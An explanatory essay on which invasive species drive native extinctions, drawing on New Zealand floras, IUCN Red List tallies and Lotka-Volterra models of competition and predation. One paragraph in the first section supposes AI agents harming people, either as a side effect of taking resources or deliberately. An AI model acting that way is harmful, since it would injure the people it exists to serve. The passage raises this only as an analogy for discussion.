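# Which invasive species drive native extinctions: predators, diseases and competitors, and what the record implies for AI agents

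## Invasive species, extinction and the kinds of harm

Invasive species are plants, animals and microbes that people have carried beyond their natural range and that have then spread and done harm. Some have helped drive native species extinct. They can eat native species, infect them, compete with them for food or light, change their habitat, or interbreed with them. Most of the extinctions that biologists have linked to introduced species involve animals that ate the native species or diseases, and few are attributed to competitors.

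The contrast is sharpest in New Zealand. Since people settled the islands, 38 of the 91 native land bird species (42%) have become extinct. *Responses of New Zealand forest birds to management of introduced mammals* gives a similar figure, a loss of 40–50% of native bird species, and attributes over half of the losses to introduced mammalian predators. Dov Sax, an ecologist at Brown University, and Steven Gaines, a marine biologist, put the documented extinctions among the country's 2,065 native plants at three, according to The New York Times (2008). By then, 2,069 alien plants were growing wild there without human help.

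Later counts change these numbers, but alien species growing wild still far outnumber extinct natives. *Naturalised plants transform the composition and function of the New Zealand flora* (Brandt, Bellingham and colleagues, 2020) lists 1,798 such aliens, or 43.9% of the country's vascular plants (ferns, conifers and flowering plants). The inventory omits cultivars, some hybrids and everything below the rank of species, and the drop from 2,069 most likely reflects how botanists count. *List of environmental weeds in New Zealand 2024* (McAlpine and Howell, 2024) describes the wild alien flora as still growing. *Conservation status of vascular plants in Aotearoa New Zealand, 2023* (de Lange, Gosden and colleagues, 2024) assessed 2,844 kinds of native plant and classed six as extinct. That list includes subspecies and 339 forms that nobody has yet formally described or named, so the rise from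 three to six does not mean that extinctions doubled. On either count, New Zealand has lost one or two native plants in every thousand.

A flora can be in poor health even if few of its species have gone extinct. The same panel classed 409 plants as threatened, 198 of them in the most severe category, and another 930 as at risk, although 665 of those are naturally uncommon. The country's Department of Conservation reported in *Weeds, browsers are bad news in plant report* (2024) that the status of 161 plants had worsened since 2017, while the status of 110 had improved.

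The contrast between birds and plants is also a poor test of predation against competition, because native plants have faced both. Forest covered about 90% of the land when Māori arrived, around 1280, and Brandt and colleagues report that non-native plants now dominate more than half of the land. Native plants have also been eaten by browsing and grazing mammals, none of which lived in the country before Europeans came. Nearly all the native plant species have survived. Part of the gap may be due to the plants themselves, since seeds can survive in the soil for years, and a few plants on a cliff can keep a species going where a flightless bird would have nowhere to hide. Evidence from New Zealand alone therefore cannot establish which harms drive extinction.

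### Alien, invasive, extinct

An alien species is one that people have brought, on purpose or by accident, to a place it had not reached by itself. Europeans brought more than 25,000 plant species to New Zealand, and all of them are alien there, even those that grow only in gardens. A naturalized species is an alien that sustains its own population in the wild, as ragwort, a weed that arrived by accident, does in New Zealand. Botanists call a plant "casual" if it appears in the wild only occasionally, or only near its cultivated parents.

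*Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* (Pyšek, Hulme and colleagues, 2020) describes two competing definitions of "invasive". Many ecologists apply the word to any established alien species that spreads fast and far from where it arrived. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the world's register of threatened species, reserves it for aliens that harm the environment, the economy or health. The house sparrow, which has spread across the whole of North America from European stock, is invasive under the ecologists' definition but meets the IUCN's only if it is shown to do harm. A species that both spreads and does harm, such as the Burmese python in Florida, is invasive under either definition. Such species are a minority of established aliens. *A scoping literature review on the impacts of non-native species* reports at least 37,000 established aliens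 worldwide and just over 3,500 invasive ones.

An endemic species lives in only one place, while a native species may also live elsewhere. All of New Zealand's native conifers are endemic, and so are 85% of its flowering plants. The New York Times confused the two terms when it wrongly wrote that all 2,065 native plants grew nowhere else on Earth. The difference matters when counting extinctions, because a native plant that also grows in Australia can disappear from New Zealand without the species going extinct.

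Three degrees of loss need separate names.

- **Extinct:** the last member of the species anywhere has died. The moa, the giant flightless birds that early settlers in New Zealand hunted, are extinct.
- **Extirpated:** the species has gone from one place but survives in another. The Pacific rat, itself an alien that came with Māori, disappeared from most of New Zealand's North Island in the 1850s and most of the South Island in the 1890s. It survives in the remote south-west, on small islands and around the Pacific.
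- **Functionally extinct:** the species survives in numbers too low to play its former part in the ecosystem. The American chestnut once dominated whole forests and now persists mostly as shoots from old roots, which a fungus kills before they mature.

An invader that eliminates a native species from nine valleys out of ten has done enormous damage but has not caused an extinction. Much of the disagreement about invasive competitors depends on whether a writer means local loss or extinction.

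### Who gains and who loses

Ecologists classify these harms by how the interaction affects each species. In predation, grazing and disease, one species gains and the other loses. Cats eat birds, goats eat shrubs, and parasites live off their hosts. The fungus that causes myrtle rust, which biologists first detected in New Zealand in 2017, also belongs in this group, although people wouldn't ordinarily call it a predator.

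Competition harms both sides, because each has less food, light, water or space than it would have without the other. In resource competition, one species harms another only by using what both need, as when an alien tree takes the light and the native seedling beneath it starves. In interference competition, one species attacks or poisons its rival, or drives it away from a resource. Neither kind of competitor depends on its rival for food the way a cat depends on its prey, and the tree would take the same light if no seedling stood beneath it.

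Habitat alteration and hybridization fit the scheme badly. In habitat alteration, the alien changes the place and the natives suffer from the change. Several of the woody plants now wild in New Zealand shed a lot of dry litter and resprout strongly after burning, in a country where natural fires were rare and few native plants have such defences. If these plants make fires more frequent, native plants may die even where no alien has eaten them or grown beside them. In hybridization, an alien breeds with a native, and if the offspring are fertile with the native parent, alien genes can spread until no pure natives remain. Hybridization can also add a species. A North American cordgrass brought to England in the nineteenth century crossed with the native small cordgrass, and the hybrids gave rise to a new species that could breed with neither parent.

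Published lists differ in what else they include. A *Scientists' warning* paper on island biodiversity adds the disruption of mutualisms, partnerships where two species help each other, such as a plant and its pollinator.

Real cases often involve several kinds of harm at once. Pacific rats disappeared from mainland New Zealand after house mice and larger European rats arrived, and the European rats may have killed Pacific rats as well as eating their food. Early observers blamed the Norway rat. According to *Abundance and Dynamics of Small Mammals in New Zealand*, recent modelling links the absence of Pacific rats on islands more strongly to the ship rat, yet all three rat species live together elsewhere in the Pacific. Nobody has established whether competition or predation caused the loss.

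The New York Times described a longer chain in the Great Lakes of North America. Quagga mussels from Ukraine filter the water and make it clearer, so more light gets in and algae bloom. When the algae die, the bacteria that feed on them use up the oxygen, and the bacteria that cause botulism multiply. Mussels take up the botulism bacteria, an introduced fish called the round goby eats the mussels, and birds that eat the gobies die by the tens of thousands. The invaders kill birds that they neither hunt nor compete with, so they are hard to classify in a table with one column for "cause".

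The word "predation" needs the most care because it is used in two senses. In the strict sense, it means animals killing and eating other animals. Some authors extend it to every interaction in which one side gains from the other's loss, including grazing and disease, and also count human hunting. They would therefore count a bird that died of malaria, a shrub that goats ate and a moa that people speared as victims of predation. The broad sense is logical in that each case involves an enemy that lives off its victim. But it inflates predation's share in any comparison with competition, and it can lead readers to blame rats and cats for extinctions caused by human hunting. The New York Times reported that introduced predators were behind four-fifths of the vertebrate extinctions that Sax and Gaines had linked to invaders, and named foxes, cats and rats as examples. A reader would naturally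 take that in the strict sense, but the article never defines the term. Readers of any such percentage need to check whether it includes disease and human hunting.

### The claim about competitors

The American ecologist Mark Davis observed in *Biotic Globalization* (2003) that new predators and pathogens had caused many well-documented extinctions, especially on islands and in lakes, while surprisingly few were attributable to competition from a new species. Predation and disease act between trophic levels, or positions in the food chain, while competition, as he used the term, acts within one level, such as between plants or between grazers. He concluded that, compared with habitat loss and interactions between levels, competition from introduced species "is not likely to be a common cause of extinctions".

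Davis's claim is about how often competitors drive native species extinct. It covers the whole world, groups of communities that exchange migrants, and most single communities, which leaves room for some local losses. Davis did not say that competitors are harmless, or that none has ever driven a native extinct.

He saw two possible explanations for the shortage of cases. Competition might cause extinctions too slowly for them to have happened yet, or it might be less dangerous. To choose between these explanations, he combined extinction data with two theories. The fluctuating resource availability hypothesis holds that newcomers enter a community mainly when resources are unused, for instance after a disturbance, so they need not take resources from the residents. The unified neutral theory treats individuals of all species on one trophic level as interchangeable, so species become common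 or rare by chance, and a widespread species takes a very long time to die out this way. Both theories fit his conclusion that competition is less dangerous, but neither is direct evidence that the natives are safe, and the possibility that competition is merely slow has not been ruled out.

The claim surprised people because it contradicted what ecologists had learned as students. According to the principle of competitive exclusion, two species that depend on the same limiting resource in the same way cannot live together indefinitely, because the better competitor ends up with all of it. Ecologists often also pictured nature as a set of niches, or ways of living, most of them already taken. If the niches are full, a new species can settle only where an old one dies out, so the arrival of some two thousand new plant species in New Zealand should have led to the extinction of about two thousand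 native ones.

Competitors can exclude native species from a pond or a hillside without driving them extinct, because natives often hold on in places where they compete better than the newcomer. Sax and Gaines looked at six islands and island groups and found that alien plants had naturalized at a steady pace for two centuries, with no sign of levelling off, and that total plant diversity had roughly doubled. James Brown of the University of New Mexico told The New York Times that 40 new freshwater fishes had settled in Hawaii and all five native species were still present. Natives may have no refuge from a predator because, as Sax told the newspaper, a predator that can eat a species can eat it everywhere that species lives.

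Critics do not find this reassuring. Brown himself said that when he asked at invaded rivers whether any native fish had died out, the usual first answer was "Not yet." He took this as a belief held without evidence, though it could also be a reasonable forecast. Anthony Ricciardi of McGill University objected that people now move species faster and farther than any natural process did, and into habitats already strained by clearance and a changing climate, so past survival is a weak guide. There is less dispute that alien predators are far more likely than alien competitors to cause extinctions. Pyšek and colleagues, who wrote their review as a warning about invasions, agree.

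Evidence on the claim that invasive competitors rarely drive native species extinct comes from counts of recorded extinctions, mathematical models, surveys of floras, field experiments, the histories of islands that rats and cats reached (and of islands from which people later removed them), studies of introduced diseases, close accounts of single invasions, and comparisons of islands with mainlands. The claim also matters for thinking about AI agents, which are programs that pursue goals by taking actions with little supervision. One agent might take computing power, energy, money or land and harm people only as a side effect, while another might act in order to harm, disable or kill them. If competitors rarely drive species extinct, people may have less to fear from the first agent than from the second, but that depends on why native species survive their competitors and whether those reasons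 would hold for people.

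## Counts of recorded extinctions and their causes

The most direct way to compare predators with competitors is to count the extinctions that each kind of invader helped cause. Nearly every such count starts from the IUCN Red List, which covers species lost since 1500. The list held assessments of 175,909 species in July 2026, according to Infobae's *Ya son casi 50.000 las especies amenazadas en la Lista Roja* (2026).

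### From an entry to a total

Specialists compare a species' numbers, range and rate of decline with fixed thresholds, then place it in a category from Least Concern to Extinct. They also record what threatened it, which requires far more judgement. According to *The IUCN Red List and invasive alien species* (Smith, 2020), they choose from twelve kinds of threat, including agriculture, pollution, climate change and "biological resource use" (hunting, fishing, gathering and logging). Another kind covers invasive and other problematic species, with a separate code for alien species. Assessors name the alien species if they can, though sometimes only as a rat or a mongoose.

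The code records that an alien species did harm, but not how. To compare predation with competition, a reader has to find the mechanism elsewhere in the entry or infer it from the invader's habits.

Szabo, Khwaja and colleagues (2012), in *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions*, scored a threat as primary if they estimated that it had caused most of a bird's decline, and as secondary if it had caused 10–49%, so a competitor that caused 5% would not be counted. For some birds, especially those lost long ago, they inferred the cause from what was harming other birds in the same place, from the order in which threats arrived, or from the bird's own weaknesses. If a flightless bird disappeared soon after rats landed, they could therefore attribute its extinction to rats even if nobody saw a rat kill one.

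Researchers count how many entries for extinct species mention each threat. One entry can mention several threats, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. Much of the disagreement between published figures comes from which groups of species researchers include and how they treat entries that list no cause.

The register also grows unevenly, so a rise in the total need not mean that species are dying out faster. *Un total de 44 especies animales, fúngicas y vegetales se extinguieron* (El Periódico, 2026) reports that the IUCN declared 44 species extinct in 2025 and up to 310 over five years. Catherine Numa, who coordinates the species programme at the IUCN's Mediterranean centre, explained that the number depends on which studies are under way and jumps when a large project publishes its results. Botanists last recorded one of the newly listed species, a tree related to ebony, in the 1850s,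 according to Down To Earth's *SOE 2026*.

### Predation and competition in the lists

Sax and Gaines (2008), in *Species invasions and extinction*, made the comparison for land vertebrates (birds, mammals, reptiles and amphibians). They found that alien species were involved in 100 of the 204 extinctions with listed causes. They counted human hunting, parasites and infectious disease as "predation". The last column below is the difference between the other two.

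| Listed cause | All 204 extinctions | The 100 involving aliens | The 104 with no alien listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predation alone | 69 | 31 | 38 |
| Predation with other causes | 85 | 67 | 18 |
| Competition alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Competition with other causes | 18 | 18 | 0 |

Competition was never the only cause of an extinction, and it rarely appeared without predation. Predation contributed to 98 of the 100 extinctions involving aliens, so at least 16 of the 18 competition cases also involved predation. At most two land vertebrates on the list could therefore have died out through competition with no predator, hunter or disease involved.

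The broad definition of predation strongly affects the figures. More than half of the extinctions with predation as the only cause (38 of 69) involved no alien, so most of the predators were presumably people. Sax and Gaines wrote that predation contributed to "close to 80%" of extinctions among all vertebrates with listed causes, though 154 of 204 is nearer 75%. The New York Times attributed that four-fifths to introduced predators, but the figure includes extinctions that involved no alien. Among extinctions that did involve aliens, predation contributed to 98%. Even in these cases, the predator may not have been the alien, since a bird that people hunted while introduced goats stripped its cover would count. Sax and Gaines report that the pattern holds when only carnivorous animals count as predators.

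Szabo and colleagues counted 279 extinct kinds of bird, of which 141 were species with no subspecies and 138 were subspecies. Invasive alien species contributed to the loss of 152 of them. They preyed on 117, degraded the habitat of 31, infected 29 and competed with 6. The predation count excludes disease and human hunting, but is still almost twenty times the competition count.

Some cases of competition may have been recorded as habitat degradation. Szabo and colleagues mention rabbits on Macquarie Island, goats on Guadalupe and sheep on Mangere Island as especially destructive. A goat that eats the plants a bird feeds on both competes with the bird and degrades its habitat, so whoever codes the extinction has to choose between the two categories. Even if all 31 cases of habitat degradation were counted as competition, the competition total would rise only to 37, less than a third of the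 total for predation.

*Invasive predators and global biodiversity loss* (Doherty, Glen and colleagues, 2016) links 30 species of invasive predatory mammal to the extinction of 87 bird, 45 mammal and 10 reptile species. These 142 species make up 58% of recent extinctions in the three groups. The study drew on about 1,000 references as well as the Red List, according to Deakin University's *Invasive predators major cause of extinctions*. The total is probably too low, because another 23 species that the predators threaten may already be extinct. It excludes extinctions linked to predators that are not mammals, such as the brown tree snake on Guam. It also excludes those linked to competitors, so it can't be used to compare the effects of predators and competitors.

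Smith lists thirteen alien species, or groups of related species, that assessors had linked to more than five extinctions each. Rats and cats come first, followed by the rosy wolfsnail, a predatory snail, with 43 extinctions. Goats have 25, pigs 22, dogs and mongooses 13 each, and rabbits 12. The red fox and a fungus that infects amphibians have nine each, and the brown tree snake and sheep have seven each. The cinnamon tree, with six, is the only plant on the list.

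Plants are far more prominent among threats to living species than among causes of recorded extinctions. Assessors linked the cinnamon tree to 203 threatened species, strawberry guava to 95 and lantana, a flowering shrub, to 63. This fits either of Davis's explanations, that competition is less dangerous or that it is just slow. A tally of completed extinctions isn't enough to tell which is right.

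There is very little direct evidence on whether alien plants drive native plants extinct. Sax and Gaines did not compare predation with competition as causes of plant extinctions because they considered the listed causes too speculative. Downey and Richardson (2016), in *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions*, found five extinct plants with alien plants among the listed causes, but no conclusive case of alien plants driving a native plant extinct by themselves. Of 196 plants on the Red List that alien plants had harmed, 17 had no other threat described. Alien plants can therefore be the only recorded threat to a native species, though it is much less clear whether they can drive it extinct.

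### Why the totals for alien species differ

Most counts record only how many extinctions involved any alien species, without separating predators from competitors. *Alien species as a driver of recent extinctions* (Bellard, Cassey and Blackburn, 2016) covered plants, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. Across the five groups, alien species were the second most common listed cause of extinction, just behind overexploitation, according to the university release *Alien plants and animals drive native species to extinction* (2016). They ranked first among amphibians, reptiles and mammals, and among vertebrates as a whole.

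Three years later, alien species were the most often listed cause of extinction for both animals and plants. Blackburn, Bellard and Ricciardi (2019), in *Alien versus native species as drivers of recent extinctions*, found aliens listed for 261 of 782 extinct animals and 39 of 153 extinct plants. Among plants the lead was narrow, at 25.5% against 23.5% for hunting and harvesting. Part of the change may come from the addition of animal groups such as spiders and millipedes to the newer count. Apart from birds, the groups covered by both studies had a smaller share of extinctions involving aliens in the 2019 study than in the 2016 one. The new ranking is therefore poor evidence that invaders had become more destructive.

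University College London's press release on the 2019 paper, *Alien species are primary cause of recent global extinctions* (2019), misstates the total as 953 extinctions. The paper gives 935, the sum of 782 animals and 153 plants, so someone probably swapped two digits. Alien species were the only listed cause of 126 extinctions, or 13% of either total.

The blank entries make a much larger difference. Assessors had listed no cause for 461 of the 935 species. Alien species contributed to 32% of extinctions if those 461 are included and 63% if they are left out. The lower figure assumes that alien species played no part in any of the unexplained extinctions, while the higher one assumes that the unexplained extinctions resembled the explained ones. Either assumption could be wrong. Assessors may find it easier to name a cause when rats or cats were present, in which case 63% would be too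 high.

Specialists often assess the species they are already worried about, so the Red List as a whole is a biased sample. Smith therefore used only groups in which the IUCN had assessed every species, such as mammals, birds, amphibians, conifers and lobsters. Alien species contributed to 165 of the 291 extinctions in those groups and were the only listed threat in 16% of them.

| Count | Species covered | Extinctions involving aliens |
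|---|---|---|
| Blackburn and colleagues | All extinct plants and animals | 300 of 935 (32%) |
| Blackburn and colleagues | The same, without blank entries | 300 of 474 (63%) |
| Smith | Fully assessed groups | 165 of 291 (57%) |
| Szabo and colleagues | Bird species | 82 of 141 (58%) |
| Szabo and colleagues | Bird subspecies | 70 of 138 (51%) |
| Sax and Gaines | Land vertebrates with a listed cause | 100 of 204 (49%) |

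The 58% in Doherty and colleagues is similar to some of these figures, but it covers only the share attributed to predatory mammals, in three groups of animals. Counts can vary even for a single invader. Blackburn and colleagues wrote that the rosy wolfsnail was thought to have wiped out at least 134 snail species, about three times the number in Smith's tally.

### Habitat loss

Habitat loss appears less often among the causes of recorded extinctions than its reputation suggests. In Smith's analysis, farming contributed to 22% of extinctions, and housing and commercial development to 5.5%. These figures understate habitat loss somewhat, because logging falls under biological resource use, which contributed to 46%.

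The order is very different among species that are threatened but still alive. Farming affects 63.5% of them, development 34.9% and alien species 25.5%. Szabo and colleagues found a similar reversal in birds, where invasive aliens rank first among past causes of extinction but fourth among present threats. They suggest that the species most vulnerable to invaders have already gone extinct. Habitat loss also tends to act gradually on continents, where a species may have many populations to lose.

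Extinctions of bird subspecies hint at this slower process. Farming contributed to 15% of the species extinctions that Szabo and colleagues examined and 32% of the subspecies extinctions. A subspecies is a regional form of a species, so its loss falls between extirpation and full extinction. Farming may often eliminate regional forms well before the whole species.

Kristen Saban and John Wiens reached a similar view in 2025 from 912 extinctions of plants and animals. Invasive species on islands caused most of the past losses in their data, but habitat destruction is now the most important threat, according to the University of Arizona's *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*. Wiens cautions in *What new extinction data reveal about the state of life on earth* (2025) that "past extinctions do not reflect current and future threats".

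Invaders and habitat loss also often appear together as causes of extinction. Blackburn and colleagues found farming among the causes of about 22% of the extinctions that involved aliens. If farmers clear most of a forest and alien plants then outcompete native plants in the remaining fragments, an assessor may reasonably list the clearance but miss the competition.

### The dispute over listed causes

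Jessica Gurevitch and Dianna Padilla objected in 2004 that the causes in the register are often guesses. Miguel Clavero and Emili García-Berthou replied in 2005 that invasive species are a leading cause of animal extinctions. Sax and Gaines later attributed the disagreement to the difficulty of establishing why any species died out. Several causes usually act together, and biologists have watched very few species from their first decline to extinction. Sax and Gaines concluded that broad trends in the best-studied groups deserve more trust than the details of any one case.

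The extinction of Steller's sea cow, a huge marine mammal, could be counted under hunting, competition, or both. *Marine conservation palaeobiology* attributes it to overhunting. Blackburn and colleagues, citing the Red List, write that competition for food from native sea urchins also contributed. In their account, people hunted the sea otters that eat urchins, so the urchins multiplied and ate most of the kelp that the sea cows lived on.

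The gap between predation and competition is too wide for ordinary mistakes to explain. Of the 100 extinctions involving alien species, assessors recorded predation as a cause in 98 and competition in 18. They would need to have recorded predation when the real cause was competition in 40 of those extinctions for the totals to be equal. Still, counting uncertain entries doesn't make them more certain, and a reply that relies on the same register can't fully answer that objection.

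A consistent bias is harder to dismiss. Predators leave evidence such as broken eggs, carcasses and feathers in a cat's stomach, while a bird that fails to breed because a competitor ate its food leaves very little. Forty separate errors also seem unlikely, but a few errors copied across many entries are more plausible. When assessors infer the cause of one extinction from what happened to neighbouring species, a single wrong belief about rats could affect a dozen entries.

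Even well-known entries can be contested, including those for Australian mammals. Wallach and Lundgren (2025), in *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions*, found no compelling evidence that foxes and cats were primary causes of the losses. *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe* rejects that conclusion and attributes it to substantial flaws in data and analysis. More entries of the same kind would not resolve this disagreement.

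Researchers can avoid relying on listed causes by comparing islands. *Past and estimated future impact of invasive alien mammals* models where island populations of threatened and extinct vertebrates disappeared, and links the losses to the presence of rats, cats, pigs, mongooses and the weasel family, along with island size, rainfall and human presence. This is some evidence that predators drive the losses, and it does not depend on an assessor's guess. However, it is a correlation, and all of these invasive mammals eat other animals at least some of the time.

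### How many predators and competitors people introduced

The number of species introduced does not explain why predators are linked to more extinctions than competing plants. Assessors have named 791 alien species as threats on the Red List, and 346 of them are plants, yet the cinnamon tree is the only plant linked to more than five extinctions. Doherty and colleagues linked 142 extinctions to only 30 species of predatory mammal.

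The comparison is less clear among animals. Rats and cats each count as one or a few species, but people carried them to many islands, and each introduction was a separate chance to cause an extinction. An alien finch that reached two islands had far fewer chances. A fair test would divide the extinctions by the number of introductions and by the number of native species each introduction exposed, but these counts aren't adjusted for either. Most of the extinctions also occurred on islands, so the totals partly reflect which species people happened to bring on ships.

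Many introduced animals fit more than one category. A rat eats the eggs and chicks of native birds, and it also eats the seeds and insects they need. If the birds disappear, an assessor will probably list predation as the cause, and may be right, but the entry can't show whether competition for food alone would have wiped them out.

The record is also least complete for the groups in which competition might matter most. IUCN assessments cover only about 7.5% of known plants and animals, and hardly any of the insects and other arthropods, which make up three-quarters of animal species. The Royal Society's *Past and future decline and extinction of species* puts known plant extinctions since 1500 at almost 600, nearly four times the 153 in the 2017 Red List data. These counts don't show how often competition played a part in the missing cases.

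The counts also leave out extinctions before 1500, which would probably add to the toll from hunting and predation. Szabo and colleagues note that fossils suggest around 2,000 bird species disappeared from Pacific islands after people arrived, most of them before 1500. The period since 1500 may also be too short to show the effects of competition, if competition is slow. An alien plant that arrived in 1850 and needs a thousand years to eliminate a native competitor would not have caused any extinctions yet.

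## Mathematical models of competition, predation and disease

We can't tell from extinction counts whether invasive competitors are less dangerous than predators or only slower to cause extinctions. Mathematical models show what would have to be true for each explanation to hold, but they can't settle the question by themselves.

### When competitors can live together

The standard model of competition takes its name from Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who worked in the 1920s. For a native and an invader, it consists of two equations:

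$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN\left(1 - \frac{N + \alpha V}{K_N}\right) \qquad \frac{dV}{dt} = sV\left(1 - \frac{V + \beta N}{K_V}\right)$$

- $N$ and $V$ are the numbers of natives and invaders, and $dN/dt$ and $dV/dt$ are the rates at which those numbers change.
- $r$ and $s$ are the growth rates per head of the native and the invader without any crowding.
- $K_N$ and $K_V$ are the carrying capacities, meaning the numbers that the habitat could support if each species had it to itself.
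- $\alpha$ is the effect of one more invader on the native's growth, relative to the effect of one more native. If $\alpha$ is 0.7, ten invaders crowd the natives as much as seven extra natives would. $\beta$ is the equivalent for the native's effect on the invader.

When the native has almost disappeared and the invader has filled the habitat, $N$ is close to zero and $V$ equals $K_V$, so the native's growth per head is $r(1 - \alpha K_V/K_N)$. The native recovers if this is positive, which requires $\alpha < K_N/K_V$. By the same reasoning, a rare invader can increase among natives if $\beta < K_V/K_N$. If both conditions hold, each species recovers whenever it becomes rare, and the two coexist. With equal carrying capacities, both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ must be less than 1, which means that each species limits itself more than it limits the other.

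Badali and Zilman (2019), in *Effects of niche overlap on co-existence, fixation and invasion*, give the numbers at which the two populations settle. For the native, it is

$$N^* = \frac{K_N - \alpha K_V}{1 - \alpha\beta}$$

If both carrying capacities are 1,000, $\alpha$ is 0.7 and $\beta$ is 0.6, the native population settles at $300/0.58$, or about 517, and the invader population at about 690, so the native loses nearly half its population but survives.

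*Synthetic Ecosystems* sets out the outcomes for other values. With equal carrying capacities, if $\alpha$ is above 1 and $\beta$ is below 1, the invader always eliminates the native, which is called competitive exclusion. If both are above 1, either species can eliminate the other, depending on which starts with the larger share. According to *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (2024), coexistence requires the rivals to be evenly matched and at least one of them to compete with itself more than with the other.

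### How quickly the loser disappears

The invader wins when $\alpha$ is 1.1. If the native's growth rate is 0.5 a year and the invader's population stays at 1,000, the native population takes about 90 years to fall from 1,000 to 1. It reaches 100 after only 12 years, but takes another 78 to fall to 1. The decline slows because the natives at first compete with each other as well as with the invader. Once they are rare, they compete almost entirely with the invader, whose advantage is slight, so the population shrinks by only about 5% a year.

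Replace the competitor with a generalist predator, one that eats several kinds of prey. The native's equation becomes

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN\left(1 - \frac{N}{K_N}\right) - aPN$$

where $P$ is the number of predators and $a$ is the attack rate, the fraction of the native population that one predator kills per year. Let other food keep the predators at 50, and let $a$ be 0.02. The same native falls from 1,000 to 1 in about 12 years.

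When the native is rare, its growth rate per head is $r - aP$, so it dies out if the attack rate times the number of predators, $aP$, exceeds its growth rate without predators, $r$. In this example, that happens with more than 25 predators. With 20, the native population would settle at 200.

| Harm to the native | Growth per head when rare | Time from 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor, α = 0.7 | +15% a year | Never |
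| Competitor, α = 1.01 | −0.5% a year | About 480 years |
| Competitor, α = 1.1 | −5% a year | About 90 years |
| Competitor, α = 2 | −50% a year | About 12 years |
| 20 predators | +10% a year | Never |
| 28 predators | −6% a year | About 78 years |
| 50 predators | −50% a year | About 12 years |

All these values are illustrative and weren't measured in a real invasion, so the contrast between 90 years and 12 comes from the choice of numbers. A competitor with an $\alpha$ of 2 eliminates the native exactly as fast as 50 predators do, because with those values the two equations are identical. The equations therefore don't imply that competition is safer than predation. If competitors are less dangerous in practice, it must be because real values of $\alpha$ are usually below 1 or barely above it, while introduced predators often kill faster than their prey can breed.

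The table also shows why the two explanations for the shortage of competitive extinctions are hard to tell apart. A native species would survive at an $\alpha$ of 0.99 and eventually die out at 1.01, but for the first century or so its population would shrink in much the same way in both cases. Slow decline can't explain everything, though. Sax, Stachowicz and colleagues note in *Ecological and evolutionary insights from species invasions* that on most oceanic islands, most native bird extinctions came before most introductions of alien birds, so competition from those birds cannot have caused them.

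### Predators with other food

The predator population in the example stays at 50 no matter how few natives remain. This is realistic for rats or cats that can live on seeds, insects or other introduced animals. *The Functional Response of a Generalist Predator* explains that the numbers of such predators need not closely follow the numbers of any one prey, and lists the extinction of rare species among the predators' possible effects.

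A specialist predator usually declines before it can finish off its prey. Its numbers follow

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = P(eaN - m)$$

where $e$ is the number of new predators produced per prey eaten and $m$ is the predator's death rate. With $a$ at 0.02 as before, $e$ at 0.1 and $m$ at 0.5 a year, the predator declines whenever there are fewer than 250 prey. The prey can then recover, and the two populations eventually settle at 250 prey and about 19 predators. *Bifurcation analysis of the predator–prey model with the Allee effect* confirms that in this simple model the two species always return to a stable balance. The result is different if the predator breeds poorly when it is scarce. The two populations may then rise and fall indefinitely, or the predator may die out.

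*Persistent prey species in the Lotka–Volterra apparent competition system* shows that, among any number of prey sharing a predator, the species with the lowest ratio of growth rate to attack rate are the most vulnerable. A flightless, ground-nesting bird that lays one egg a year has a low growth rate and a high attack rate. Other prey can add to the threat, since introduced rabbits may sustain the cats that eat the last native birds.

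A model with a constant attack rate overstates the danger from some generalist predators. A predator that is catching and eating one kind of prey has less time to hunt another. Some predators also switch to whichever prey is common, so their attack rate on a native species falls as that species becomes rare. The native may then survive in small numbers without recovering. Switching wouldn't help a bird whose nests a rat finds by accident while foraging for something else.

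### Why competition eases for a rare species

When the native is alone at its carrying capacity of 1,000, crowding by other natives stops its growth. When it is rare and faces 1,000 invaders with an $\alpha$ of 0.7, the crowding is equivalent to only 700 natives, so its population can grow even though each invader competes as strongly as before and there may be more of them. The invaders run short of what they need before they use up what the native needs, perhaps because the two species root at different depths or eat seeds of different sizes. Rare prey get no such relief from a generalist predator, because rarity doesn't by itself make them harder to kill.

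Evidence suggests that plant species do limit themselves more than they limit each other. *Competition and coexistence in plant communities* (Adler, Smull and colleagues, 2018) screened more than 5,400 publications and found 39 studies that measured both effects. In two-thirds of the species pairs, both effects were harmful, and competition within a species was on average four to five times stronger than competition between species. This corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.2 to 0.25 in the model, far below the 0.7 in the first example.

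That average probably overstates how safe natives are from a new arrival, because plants that had already excluded one another would not be growing together for anyone to study. Tuck and colleagues (2018) suggest that competition also pushes each species into the places where it competes best. If so, a survey in those places would find little sign of the rivals that keep the species out elsewhere, and removing those rivals would help it more than the measured effects predict.

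Experiments have also found exceptions. *Competitive ability underpins the effect of spatial aggregation on plant performance* (Shinohara and Ohsaki, 2025) pooled 89 observations from 12 studies in which researchers grew plants either in clumps of their own species or mixed at random with others. Some species did better in clumps, especially those shorter than their competitors, which shows that a plant's own kind are not always its worst neighbours. A tall invader could therefore harm a short native more than the native harms itself, at least in the fertile, well-watered plots typical of these experiments.

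The process of establishment also favours harmless invaders. Badali and Zilman calculated the chance that a single newcomer would found a lasting population among equally competitive residents. In large populations, this chance is roughly 1 minus the overlap between their niches, measured by $\alpha$ when the two species affect each other equally. A newcomer with an overlap of 0.7 succeeds about 30% of the time, and one with an overlap of 0.95 about 5%. The aliens most similar to a native species, which might harm it most through competition, are therefore the least likely to establish. People improve their odds by introducing the same species repeatedly or in large numbers.

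### Refuges and varied habitats

The models so far have treated the habitat as uniform. Suppose instead that an island has a valley where $\alpha$ is 1.1 and a ridge where it is 0.7, each with room for 1,000 plants of either species. If $\beta$ is 0.6 in both places and few seeds travel between them, the native disappears from the valley but settles at about 517 plants on the ridge. The invader would eliminate the native completely only if $\alpha$ were at least 1 everywhere the native can live.

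Fifty predators in each habitat, attacking at the same rate, would eliminate the native from both. This is the reasoning behind Sax's remark to The New York Times that a predator can eat its prey wherever the prey lives, though the remark is too sweeping because prey can have refuges too. In the example, the native survives wherever the attack rate is below 0.01, such as on a cliff that the predator climbs badly or an islet it has never reached. Such refuges require something that keeps the predator away from its food, whereas refuges from competition arise whenever two species do best in different conditions.

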